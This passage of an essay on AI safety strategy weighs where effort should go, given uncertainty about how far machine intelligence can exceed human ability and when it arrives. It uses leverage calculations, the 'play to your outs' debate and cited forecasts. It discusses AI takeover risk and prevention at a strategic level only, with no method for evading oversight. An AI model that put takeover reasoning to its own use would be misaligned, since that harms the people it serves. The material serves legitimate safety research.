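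Time has the opposite effect. The effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field grew, has expanded by roughly 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years. But a movement can lose its money or purpose in that time.

Influence over the people who build AI is another reason safety effort could count for more if advanced AI arrives early. Many safety researchers now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. Forethought expects them to have much less access to a project run by a government, and less still if the leading projects are in China.

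Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the paper, also consider how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. They each estimated the chances of avoiding other serious failures, such as a handful of people seizing control or society settling on bad values too early. Both rated a future with a 2035 arrival highest, about 30–50% more valuable than one with a 2027 arrival. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. These figures are very rough. MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, and they consider the general point more important than the numbers.

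The definition of leverage used so far counts every avoided catastrophe as equally valuable. But if aligned superintelligence could make the future far better than human-level AI could, preventing catastrophe would be more valuable in a high-ceiling world, and a smaller reduction in risk might be enough to justify the effort there.

Other work aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, for instance by preventing people from using AI to stage coups. This work helps only if humanity keeps control, so its value keeps rising with p instead of peaking at 50%. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing such work focus on later dates, when it thinks a takeover is less likely. By the same reasoning, they would focus on whichever ceiling is safer.

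Nobody has published comparable estimates of how much a given amount of effort would help if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high or low, and the likely factors conflict. AI near the human level resembles systems that researchers can already study, so researchers probably have a better idea of what would help. But companies also have strong commercial reasons to make such systems reliable, so other people's work may add less. Work on AI far beyond human ability is probably more neglected but also more speculative.

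In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists many of the same considerations as Shlegeris and finds the same split between optimists and pessimists. If the overall chance of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from advanced AI arriving unusually early, so people who most want to prevent catastrophe should prepare for that. If the chance is very high, the worlds where humanity survives are probably those where AI arrives later, and investing in them may do more good. Delaney leans slightly towards acting on early dates but is unsure how the considerations balance.

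One of Delaney's reasons is that people who prepare for an early arrival can change their plans if AI turns out to be slow, while those who prepare for a late one may have no time to adjust. Something similar could apply to ceilings. If AI levelled off near the human level, people who had prepared for superintelligence might have time to turn to other problems, assuming the AI already in use was not dangerous enough to defeat them first. If AI kept improving, people who had prepared only for human-level systems might have very little time to adjust. This gives some support to early work on the high-ceiling world, even for a planner who expects a little extra effort to achieve less there. The advantage is weaker for work that takes many years in either world. Delaney makes the same exception for building a community of researchers, which people cannot rush at the end.

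Delaney also argues that people who agree on all the probabilities should still specialise differently, with employees of leading AI companies concentrating on very early arrival and students still at school on later dates. Forethought similarly distinguishes experienced researchers, who can start work today, from funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. A security engineer who can protect today's data centres and a mathematician looking for guarantees about far more capable systems could also reasonably target different ceilings, even if they agree on how likely each one is.

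## What does "playing to your outs" recommend, and when does it mislead?

People who think humanity is near the bottom of the success curve have to choose between plans that will probably all fail. Some writers on AI risk have borrowed a rule for this from players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can often survive another turn or two by limiting the damage, but will usually lose anyway. The rule is to work out which draw could still win the game, which players call an "out", and to play as if it were coming.

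A well-known example comes from the semifinal of a professional tournament in Honolulu. Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel, with three life points left to Ruel's seven, and he had a spell that did four points of damage. As Snyder recounts in *Char To The Face*, one commentator wanted Jones to use it on an attacking creature. Jones thought this would only delay his defeat by a turn. He aimed the spell at Ruel instead, leaving him on three, and then drew a card that did the last three points of damage. The win earned him an extra $16,000.

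*Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy column from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, explains the reasoning. Suppose only one card can save the losing player, and it destroys every creature on the table. The player can carry on as usual, or can save life points and hold a creature back to be in a strong position if the card arrives.

| | The card comes | The card doesn't come |
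|---|---|---|
| Player carries on as usual | Probably loses | Loses |
| Player prepares for the card | Probably wins | Loses |

If only one card can win the game, preparing for it doesn't reduce the player's chances, because without it the player loses anyway. This holds even if the deck has only one copy. If ordinary play could also win, preparing for the card might make that less likely, so the player would have to compare the two approaches.

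Wizards of the Coast gives the opposite advice to players who are ahead. They should ask which card could still let the opponent win, and play as if the opponent were about to draw it. Shlegeris similarly advises optimists about AI to aim at worse worlds than they expect, and pessimists to aim at better ones.

### Ladish's alternative to "death with dignity"

The phrase entered the debate about AI in 2022 through Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish, who works on AI risk, was objecting to "death with dignity", Yudkowsky's slogan for raising humanity's log-odds of survival. He accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that raising the log-odds was the right aim, but he found the slogan depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their own lives. His friend Eli Rose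 suggested "play to your outs", a phrase from Magic, while they were discussing Yudkowsky's post.

Ladish said the strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. A good player who is losing knows that most ways the game could go end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. Ladish also warned that life is much more complicated than Magic, so nobody should just wait for a particular card. People might have to spend most of their time searching for outs before they could play to any. They could look for alignment methods that might work, for extremely talented researchers, or for policies that would give the field more time and make companies less inclined to race.

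In the discussion that followed, Ladish said he did not know of any outs, but was working on things he thought an out might require and hoping someone would find one. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* saw this as a different strategy from that of a card player, who can justify a move by naming the card that would make it succeed. The commenter compared the plans they found most promising to tidying a whole program because nobody knows where the bugs are. "Dignity" could be a useful guide for choosing between such plans, since people may be able to tell which is saner and more careful even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%.

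As long as nobody knows of an out, the two slogans recommend much the same work. They differ when someone thinks they have found one, because "playing to your outs" encourages that person to bet on it, while Yudkowsky advises them to be suspicious.

The evidence about motivation is thin. A leading alignment researcher had told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism was discouraging. Ladish was very confident that the talk of dying was bad for his own work, but much less sure that his alternative would suit most people. Another commenter thought people might need both, first a period of accepting how bad the situation was and then something more hopeful to think about while working.

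### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky's main worry was that people would deal with bad odds by assuming them away. He had already written about this in 2017, in MIRI's dialogue between Amber, the drone investor, and Coral, the security expert. Amber suggests reasoning as if everything Coral has told her were false. If Coral is right, Amber will probably fail, so any success must come in worlds where Coral is wrong. Amber says she reasons this way whenever success starts to seem unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but thinks doing it more than once is madness.

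Amber's reasoning resembles the leverage argument. She has noticed that her effort matters only in some worlds, so she wants to aim it at those. Her mistake is to start acting as if she were already in one of them. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave several reasons why this goes wrong even for someone who cares only about results.

He argued that in most worlds where humanity survives, people kept working on the situation they really believed they were in until something went unexpectedly well and they were ready to use it. Survival is less likely to come from betting on a particular long shot, because good luck is unlikely to take the exact form someone chose in advance.

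He also thought that people rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that the ceiling on machine intelligence is low, that companies will not race each other, that governments will cooperate, that dangerous behaviour will show up in tests, and that there are at least ten years left. She gives each of these a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

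0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or about 0.24%. Even a plan that was certain to prevent catastrophe in that world, where it would otherwise have been inevitable, would add only 0.24 percentage points to humanity's overall chance. She could achieve more by assuming only a low ceiling and improving the odds there by a single percentage point, which would add 0.3 points overall.

Such assumptions are often connected, which raises the chance that they all hold. For example, a low ceiling might make dangerous behaviour easier to detect. If the first assumption had a 30% chance and each later one had an 80% chance given those before it, all five would hold about 12% of the time. So relying on many assumptions is not always fatal, but people need to count them and ask how they are related. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason like Amber usually do neither.

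Yudkowsky also objected to the schemes themselves. He argued that people who answer every criticism with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" have no way to discover that their plan is bad. He expected such plans to do active harm and to take resources from people preparing for the situation as it appeared to be. He also thought they would almost never work. If a scheme in a complicated, untested field seems to have a 40% chance, he wrote, its real chance is zero. He had no data to support such a steep discount, but he compared alignment to rocketry and computer security, where designs that look sound often fail.

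### What any success would require

Ladish agreed that his phrase might encourage people to rely on what Yudkowsky called "comfortable improbabilities". He distinguished these from things that must work for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and he thought it reasonable to start work on one of them even if the others were unlikely to be ready in time.

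Suppose that survival requires five independent things, each with a 30% chance. Raising one of them to 40% increases the chance of survival from 0.24% to 0.32%, a gain of about 0.08 percentage points. If other people raised the remaining four to 80% each, the same work would add about four percentage points. Its value depends heavily on what everyone else achieves, as it does when several projects each double the odds.

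The distinction also changes what people do, even when they agree on how likely companies are to avoid racing. Someone who assumes companies won't race has no reason to work on preventing it, while someone who thinks humanity will survive only if companies don't race has a strong reason to do so.

People can still be wrong about what is necessary. A person who sees no other way to survive may conclude that a drastic plan to delay AI has to work, even though someone else has a better idea. Ladish's distinction depends on people knowing a good deal about which routes to success exist.

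### Outs that nobody knows about

In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Joe Collman objected that people in real life, unlike Magic players, don't know what their outs are. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. Someone who plays to the few they know about may ruin other outs without noticing. They can make this mistake without consciously believing that nobody on Earth has a better approach, just by forgetting to ask whether anyone does.

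Another commenter thought this was a reason to drop the phrase. Even in games only slightly more complex than Magic, outs can be very hard to identify. One out may simply be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case sensible ordinary play is usually better than a gamble. This matters for anyone pessimistic about AI, because a planner who has overestimated the danger could turn a manageable situation into a lost one by taking desperate measures.

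Magic players do not always know their outs either. Wizards of the Coast notes that some positions are too complex to analyse fully, and advises players in them to complicate the game further so that something unexpected can happen. It also advises them never to concede early, because the winning draw may be one they had not thought of. Refusing to concede makes sense for AI safety too, but complicating the situation is harder to recommend, since a more confused contest between companies or governments could easily make catastrophe more likely.

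Games differ most from life when a plan can do harm. Collman pointed out that inventing a plan that does huge damage is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem. Even if most readers took the phrase sensibly, a few who decided that dangerous plans were necessary could outweigh them. Ladish called this a legitimate concern. He had already said in his essay that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work, and he added that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But that attack killed more than a dozen people, so incompetence offers only limited protection.

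Plans can also do harm without being violent. One commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warned that a clever campaign of psychological warfare against OpenAI would backfire on the people who ran it. Another imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, each playing to their own outs, and expected them to do a lot of unrelated things that often worked against each other. A card player controls a hand alone, but AI safety has many players on the same side, and one person's gamble may use up something another person's plan needs.

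Even a genuine out may not be worth taking. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so a player can sacrifice everything for a tiny chance of winning. Another commenter compared a drastic measure that would improve humanity's chances by 2% with one that would improve them by 0.02%. The larger improvement might justify a great deal of pain, but the smaller one might not. "Playing to your outs" recommends either measure if it is the best chance available, and discourages people from asking whether that chance is good enough to justify the pain.

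### Assuming that the ceiling is low

It would be risky to assume that AI can't become vastly smarter than people on the grounds that we are lost if it can. This reasoning is Amber's argument applied to machine intelligence. The claim that high-ceiling worlds are lost is disputed, but the risk would remain even if they nearly were.

Yudkowsky's point about surviving worlds is weaker here than against a single clever scheme, because a low ceiling is a much broader possibility. Suppose a planner has a 30% credence in a low ceiling and thinks humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, but only a 2% chance if the ceiling is high. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 22.4%, and low-ceiling worlds account for about 94% of it. On these figures, preparing for a low ceiling does not rely on a miracle. The danger of compounding assumptions remains, since the planner may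 also assume that companies will behave well and that governments will cooperate.

Ladish's defence does not help much, because people cannot work on lowering the ceiling the way they can work on a treaty or a training method that has to succeed. The closest they can come is to stop AI from reaching its ceiling, as governments agree to do for a decade in AI 2040. A planner who assumes that AI will level off by itself would see less need for such an agreement, even though it could be one of the few outs in a high-ceiling world.

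Choosing work for its effect in low-ceiling worlds can still be legitimate. The planner must keep her credence in a low ceiling where the evidence puts it, and use it only to weight her effort. She must also count any harm her plan would do if the ceiling turned out to be high. Let q be her credence in a low ceiling, G the amount by which the plan raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe there, and D the amount by which it lowers that chance if the ceiling is high. The plan improves humanity's overall chance only if

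qG > (1 − q)D

Suppose she is considering a policy of spreading powerful AI widely so that no single company can dominate. Her credences are the same as before, and the policy would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by two percentage points in low-ceiling worlds but cut it from 2% to 1% in high-ceiling worlds. The expected gain is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points, and the expected loss is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7 points, so the policy does slightly more harm than good. If she had treated high-ceiling worlds as already lost, she would have counted the loss as zero and gone ahead.

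Because she bases her credence on the evidence, she would still tell a government, if asked, that AI probably will not level off near the human level. And if someone found a promising way to oversee vastly superhuman systems, she could see that high-ceiling worlds had become a better target and move some of her effort there.

A *FAQ* from August 2026 on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children, meets part of this standard. Its author wants to produce much more intelligent people who might solve alignment, and explicitly recommends playing to outs. The author admits that the work would be almost useless if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, and reduces the estimated benefit to account for that possibility. If such AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year, saving the world after 40 years instead of 50 lowers the risk by about five percentage points. At 10% a year the benefit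 is about one point, and by the same formula it drops to roughly a hundredth of a point at 20%. The estimate therefore still depends on the planner's beliefs about timing, which can overturn its conclusion. But it leaves out the ways more intelligent people might increase the danger from AI.

The same test applies to planning for a high ceiling. Yampolskiy's advice to assume maximally capable AI is a reasonable requirement for a safety design. But officials who took it as a forecast might adopt emergency powers over computing and research that would do lasting damage if AI levelled off near human ability.

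## What happens when both arguments go into one calculation?

The concentration argument and the leverage argument rely on different numbers, but a planner can multiply those numbers together. She needs four for each kind of world:

- c, her credence that this world is the actual one
- p, the chance of avoiding catastrophe there without her extra effort
- d, her traction, meaning how far one unit of extra effort raises the log-odds of success there
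- v, the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe there

Since a small push raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p)d, the value of a unit of effort aimed at that world is

c × p(1 − p) × d × v

which is the same as

c(1 − p) × p × d × v

The first factor in the second version, c(1 − p), is the probability that this world is the actual one and ends in catastrophe. The concentration argument is based only on this factor. The leverage argument adds the rest, p × d, which is the fraction of a world's risk that a little extra work removes. With d at 0.1, the work removes almost a tenth of the risk in a world with a 97% chance of success, but only a thousandth of it in a world with a 1% chance.

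The concentration argument is missing the premise that p × d × v is the same in every world. Effort should follow risk if and only if that premise holds. If the chance of success is 10% under a high ceiling and 97% under a low one, the premise requires d × v to be almost ten times as large in the high-ceiling world.

People in the effective altruism movement often choose between problems by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. The appendix to Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) relates that method to the success curve. In the notation used here, importance is the remaining risk times what is at stake, c(1 − p)v, and p × d combines tractability and neglectedness.

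American presidential candidates face a similar problem, because a visit to a state that is certain to vote for one party is wasted however large the state is. In *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, Strömberg (2008) calculated that candidates should concentrate on states that are both very close and likely to decide the national result. The correlation between the visits his model recommended and those the candidates actually made was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004. Campaigns can tell from opinion polls which states are close, but nothing similar measures the ceiling on machine intelligence, so all the figures for worlds below are illustrative.

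### Two worlds

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the ceiling is high and an 80% chance that it is low. If it is low, she puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 97%. She assumes traction and value are equal in the two worlds. The table shows what happens as she becomes more pessimistic about the high-ceiling world.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe if the ceiling is high | Risk share of the high-ceiling world | Its leverage, relative to the low-ceiling world |
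|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.085 |

Her growing pessimism hardly affects the risk share, because a world that already ends in catastrophe half the time can at most become twice as risky. But leverage falls by a factor of 25. The two worlds come out equal when the chance of success under a high ceiling is about 13%. Between there and about 87%, both arguments favor the high-ceiling world. Below 13%, they conflict, and the conflict grows as the chance shrinks.

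The planner has to choose between projects, and one project can help in both worlds. Its value is the sum of what it achieves in each. In the middle row of the table, a project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds only if the ceiling is high raises humanity's overall chance by 0.18 percentage points, and one that adds 0.1 only if the ceiling is low raises it by 0.23. A third project that adds 0.06 in each world raises it by 0.25, more than either of the others, even though it helps less in the world each one targets. This favours work on problems that occur at any level of ability, such as finding out whether an AI is lying. If a project does harm in one of the worlds, its d there is negative, which lowers the sum.

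### A world in between

The ceiling could also lie between these extremes. AI might become clearly better than the best human experts without leaving people, helped by weaker AI systems, unable to check its work. Suppose the planner adds such a world and revises her other figures, again with equal traction and value:

| World | Credence | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Risk share | Share of total leverage |
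|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 0.5 | 99% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle | 0.3 | 60% | 38% | 83% |
| High ceiling | 0.2 | 5% | 60% | 11% |

Under the concentration argument, she would focus on the high-ceiling world, which holds most of the risk. Under a crude version of the leverage argument, which rules out that world as lost, she might focus on the low-ceiling one, where almost nothing is left to fix. The calculation favours the middle world by a wide margin. Leaving the high-ceiling figures unchanged, she could cut her credence in the middle world from 30% to 4%, or instead raise its chance of success to nearly 97%, before its leverage fell to that of the high-ceiling world.

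The result depends on my assumption that the middle world's chance of success is near the steep part of the curve, which nobody has shown.

The same pattern can appear when people sort the possible worlds by something other than the ceiling. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted them by how much political and corporate will there is to prevent an AI takeover. He put the risk at 7% with the most will and 75% with the least, but recommended focusing mainly on the cases in between.

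### Large pushes

The formula is accurate only for small changes, because it treats the success curve as a straight line. In the two-world example with a 10% chance of success under a high ceiling, a little extra effort is better aimed at the low-ceiling world. But a whole research programme might raise the log-odds by 1 in whichever world it targets, multiplying the odds of success by about 2.7. The chance of success would then rise from 10% to 23.2% in the high-ceiling world, a gain of 13.2 points, or from 97% to 98.9% in the low-ceiling world, a gain of 1.9 points. Weighted by credence, these gains are 2.6 and 1.5 points, so the high-ceiling world would be the better target for the programme.

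The high-ceiling world becomes the better target when the push reaches about 0.3, which improves the odds of a good outcome by about 35%. The low-ceiling world contributes only 2.4 points of risk, so even a perfect solution there could not gain more than that, while the high-ceiling world contributes 18. As a push grows, its effect in each world approaches the whole of that world's risk, so the concentration argument is correct for an effort large enough to solve the problem completely. If the high-ceiling world starts with a 1% chance of a good outcome, however, the push has to multiply the odds by about 14 before that world becomes the better target.

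Splitting the programme evenly between the two worlds would gain 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 for putting everything into the high-ceiling world. *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns* (Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2008) studies this kind of problem for projects whose benefits follow an S-shaped curve. Vaccination is one of its examples. The first few doses in a town do little for everyone else, because the disease still spreads, but once enough people are immune the whole town is largely safe. A health agency with a small stock of vaccine may therefore do better to use it all in one town than to split it between two.

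For two identical projects with a symmetrical curve, they proved that the whole budget should go to one project until the budget reaches twice the amount that brings a single project to the steepest point. Beyond that, each project should get half, so the favoured project loses half its money as soon as the budget passes this threshold. With other curves, the best split can be unequal for a while, and one project's funding can shrink as the total grows. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, a paper on computing such splits, shows that the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate, which means that no known method handles every large case quickly. But a planner with only two or three worlds can try the possible splits on a spreadsheet.

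One researcher's contribution is always small, but it may add to a large combined effort. If colleagues are already going to raise the high-ceiling world from 10% to 23%, their work will move it to a steeper part of the curve, where one more person has about 1.5 times the leverage of one more person working on the low-ceiling world. Without those colleagues, the ratio is 0.77. Two researchers who agree on c, p, d and v could therefore choose differently because they disagree about what everyone else will do.

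### Uncertainty within a world

The calculation so far uses a single known chance of success for each world. But "10% if the ceiling is high" is more likely an average over hopeless and manageable cases, and the spread among those cases matters here just as it does for an overall estimate of the risk.

Forethought illustrates this with a campaign for a new city bill that has even odds of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying them could easily change the result. If the mayor has already decided, most members will follow the mayor, and the campaigners just don't know which way, then lobbying will probably achieve little. The exact relationship is short enough to derive here. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p², and the average of p² is the square of the average plus the variance. So, writing m for the average chance of success,

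average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p

For a given average p, more spread always means less leverage. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, its average is 50%, which would give a leverage of 0.25 if there were no spread. Subtracting the variance of 0.2401 leaves only 0.0099.

A planner could easily overlook this in the three-world example. Suppose she merges the middle and high-ceiling worlds into a single "above human level" world. The merged world has a credence of 0.5 and an average chance of success of 38%, which suggests a leverage of 0.118. The correct figure, found by calculating the leverage of each world separately and adding the two, is 0.082. Merging the worlds overstates her leverage by almost half and hides that nearly all of it comes from the middle world.

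Forethought applied the result to "flourishing", which means humanity reaching a mostly great future, given that it survives. The paper defines the true chance of flourishing by a thought experiment in which many copies of today's civilisation run with tiny differences. The chance is the fraction of surviving copies that flourish. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the text, thought this fraction was most likely close to zero, with some chance of a middling or high value. On his figures, the uncertainty cut the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. He guessed that the reduction for survival was smaller, partly because nuclear near misses are evidence against worlds where survival is guaranteed. Moorhouse was struck by how small the reductions were, even for distributions that looked almost predetermined, and was cautious about drawing large conclusions from them.

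Uncertainty can also increase leverage, if it raises the average chance of success. Owen Cotton-Barratt made this point in reply to an earlier essay by Moorhouse, finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*. Someone whose best guess is that a problem is too hard to solve should be more hopeful after allowing for the possibility that it is easier. Suppose the planner's best guess for the high-ceiling world is odds of 1 to 99, but she thinks the true odds are equally likely to be ten times better or ten times worse. The average chance of success is then 4.6% instead of 1%, and her leverage is more than four times what it would be under the single guess. Nearly all of that leverage comes from the case with better odds. This is consistent with the variance formula, because the average has risen along with the variance.

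The formula also requires traction, d, to be independent of p. If high-ceiling worlds are hopeless mainly because nobody knows what to work on, d is lowest where p is lowest, and a planner who uses the average d will get the wrong answer. Moorhouse's 2024 essay illustrates the problem with a coin flip that decides which of two puzzles goes in a box. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about even, so an hour's work might seem to be worth $250. It is actually worth less than $1, because the large prize is attached to the puzzle that is practically impossible. High-ceiling worlds may combine a large v with a small p in the same way, so the planner has to multiply the factors within each world before adding up the results.

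### Dividing the effort

If traction and slopes stayed the same however much effort people had already spent, all the effort should go to whichever world has the highest value per unit of effort. But traction usually falls as a field grows.

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains why the fall often follows a simple pattern. When people don't know even roughly how much work a problem needs, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose the problem could need anything from a thousand to a million researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Every doubling within that range then adds 10 percentage points, so going from 2,000 researcher-years to 4,000 helps as much as going from 200,000 to 400,000. A doubling adds less if the range is wider, for example only 6 points if it runs from a hundred to ten million.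 Cotton-Barratt notes that the pattern breaks down when people know something about the size of the task, such as that it includes a long stretch of routine work.

His model concerns the chance of success itself, while the calculation here needs log-odds. The two fit together if the logarithm of the difficulty follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, because the log-odds of success then rise in proportion to the logarithm of effort. Let E be the total effort that everyone devotes to a world, and let a be the rise in log-odds each time E grows by a factor of about 2.7. One more unit of effort then has a traction of a/E, and its value is

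c × p(1 − p) × a × v / E

A field gets the most from its resources when adding one person would be equally valuable in every world, since otherwise it could gain by moving someone from one world to another. If the slopes stay roughly fixed, E must be proportional to c × p(1 − p) × a × v. If a and v are the same in every world, the field should divide its effort in proportion to leverage, measured for the same percentage increase in effort in each world. In the three-world example, it would put 83% into the middle world, 11% into the high-ceiling world and 6% into the low-ceiling world. In the two-world example, the high-ceiling world would get 68% of the effort if its chance of success were 50%, 44% if it were 10%, and 8% if it were 1%.

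These shares are for the whole field, so a newcomer should consider where people already work. If 90% of researchers were working on the middle world and 5% on each of the others, the next researcher would achieve most in the high-ceiling world, despite its small share of the leverage. The rule also assumes that total effort will not change much. If the field were about to grow tenfold, the worlds could move to different parts of the curve, and the results for large pushes would then apply.

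How much could *a* differ between worlds? Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued that problems are unlikely to differ enormously in tractability, which he measured as the expected fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. He took 10% as typical. One doubling would solve a problem ten times as tractable, and people rarely find such problems unsolved. A problem one-tenth as tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance of success, which he thought too pessimistic for most solvable problems.

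Kwa's measure corresponds to p × a, so a planner who multiplies it by the slope p(1 − p) would count the difficulty of a nearly lost world twice. With equal a, a world at 1% is already 97 times less tractable than a world at 97%, and that gap covers almost his entire range. But he allowed exceptions for problems that may be impossible and problems nobody knows how to attack. Physicists do not work on teleportation, for instance, because they have no idea where to start. Some pessimists regard alignment for vastly superhuman AI as that kind of problem, so the range gives them little reassurance.

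### Which worlds the effort saves

The last factor, v, is the value of the future in the worlds that a particular effort saves. As Philip Trammell pointed out in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), this may differ from the value of an average future in which humanity survives. Suppose we don't know whether human violence will keep declining or keep producing world wars. An asteroid is equally likely to strike in either case, so deflecting it saves an average world. Preventing nuclear war disproportionately saves violent worlds, where such a war is more likely to start. If violent worlds have worse futures, preventing nuclear war may be less valuable than deflecting the asteroid, even if it prevents just as much extinction. For the extreme case, where a violent world's future would be worse than nothing, Trammell compared the risk of war to a fuse that cuts the power before the house burns down.

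A reader objected that much of the nuclear danger comes from accidents, which are not a sign of a violent future. Trammell agreed that this might leave little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another reader guessed that the argument would favour work on AI over work on nuclear weapons, and that within AI safety it would count against methods that might produce "almost aligned" AI. The same reader doubted that the question was worth more than a few days' study. Lukas Gloor wrote in 2022 that he often used this reasoning when comparing projects but was not sure it ever led him to a useful conclusion.

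It is unclear whether the argument favors work on high-ceiling or low-ceiling worlds. Aligned superintelligence could make v much larger in high-ceiling worlds, but extra effort saves only the worlds that would otherwise have failed. Many of those would have careless companies or weak governments, which might let a few people use the superintelligence to rule everyone else. Gloor suggested that alignment research would be worth more if combined with efforts to build careful coalitions of developers, because in the worlds where the research matters, somebody would otherwise have built a misaligned AI.

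These differences disappear if every future is either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, since every rescued world would then have almost the same value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this view, partly because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves.

A planner needs only the ratio of v between worlds, which is easier to estimate than its absolute size. In work for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor estimated the value of futures with different AI arrival dates, on a scale where 1 means near-certain success at every later challenge. For a 2027 arrival, Taylor's estimate was 0.21 and MacAskill's was 0.044. Most of the gap came from their estimates of the chance that enough people with good values would hold power, which Taylor put at 57% and MacAskill at 16%. For a 2035 arrival, their estimates were 0.27 and 0.068. They disagreed by a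 factor of four or five about the value of each future, but only modestly about how much better the later date was, which Taylor's figures put at about 1.3 times as good and MacAskill's at about 1.5 times.

### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the two-world example with a 10% chance of success under a high ceiling. In that example, a small effort is worth 0.77 times as much in the high-ceiling world as in the low-ceiling one. Each row changes only one input.

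| Input | Less favourable to the high-ceiling world | Result | More favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the ceiling is high | 1% | 0.085 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the ceiling is low | 10% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| Credence in a high ceiling | 10% | 0.34 | 40% | 2.1 |
| Traction, high relative to low | one third | 0.26 | 3 times | 2.3 |
| Value, high relative to low | two thirds | 0.52 | 1.5 times | 1.2 |

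Every input can change which of the two worlds ranks higher within these ranges, but the first two have the largest effects. Moving the chance of success under a high ceiling from 1% to 50% changes the result 25-fold, while moving the credence in a high ceiling from 10% to 40% changes it only sixfold, even though debates about the ceiling tend to concentrate on that credence. The danger from AI near the human level matters almost as much as the chance of success. If such AI is nearly harmless, little is left to do in low-ceiling worlds, and the high-ceiling world becomes the better target even with a 10% chance of success.

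The table changes one input at a time, but people who disagree usually disagree about several. Those who think a high ceiling leaves humanity a 1% chance mostly think so because they see no method that would work, so they should also expect less traction. With both inputs that pessimistic, marginal effort on the high-ceiling world is worth about 3% as much as on the low-ceiling one. Someone who believes a workable method exists might instead assume a 50% chance and three times the traction, which makes effort on the high-ceiling world more than six times as valuable.

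## How much of the danger depends on AI far above human level?

The planner's probability for a high ceiling and her estimate of the danger from weaker AI were only illustrations, but there is evidence about both. People who make the concentration argument often grant that a high ceiling is unlikely but say that most of the risk comes from that case anyway, and they could be wrong on either point.

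### Room above the human brain

The case for a high ceiling starts from the brain's physical limits. Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, a tiny fraction of the speed of light. The brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can fill several buildings. People can keep only a few items in working memory, while an AI system can keep several books in view at once. Its owner can also copy it with everything it has learned. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that today's AI already works about ten times as fast as a person.

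Evolution gives no reason to think that human intelligence is the maximum. It favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce on a limited supply of food, and people began building a technological civilisation almost as soon as they could. Bostrom concluded that we are probably closer to the least intelligent species capable of this than to the most intelligent species possible.

AI could be fast and easy to copy even if the ceiling on its intelligence were low, so neither speed nor copying shows that the ceiling is high. The argument from evolution is stronger because it concerns the quality of each mind. But it shows only that better minds are possible, and a better mind might not do much better at the tasks that bring power.

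### Forecasting and irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", which is the error that even the best performer would make because the outcome is partly random. They think trained people are already close to this limit in forecasting and persuasion, for example.

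In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes several limits on human ability. People are limited in chess by how much they can compute, in writing by the task itself, and in medical research by a lack of knowledge. He says most tasks are not like chess.

The standard way of scoring forecasts makes irreducible error precise. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the average score is

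q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

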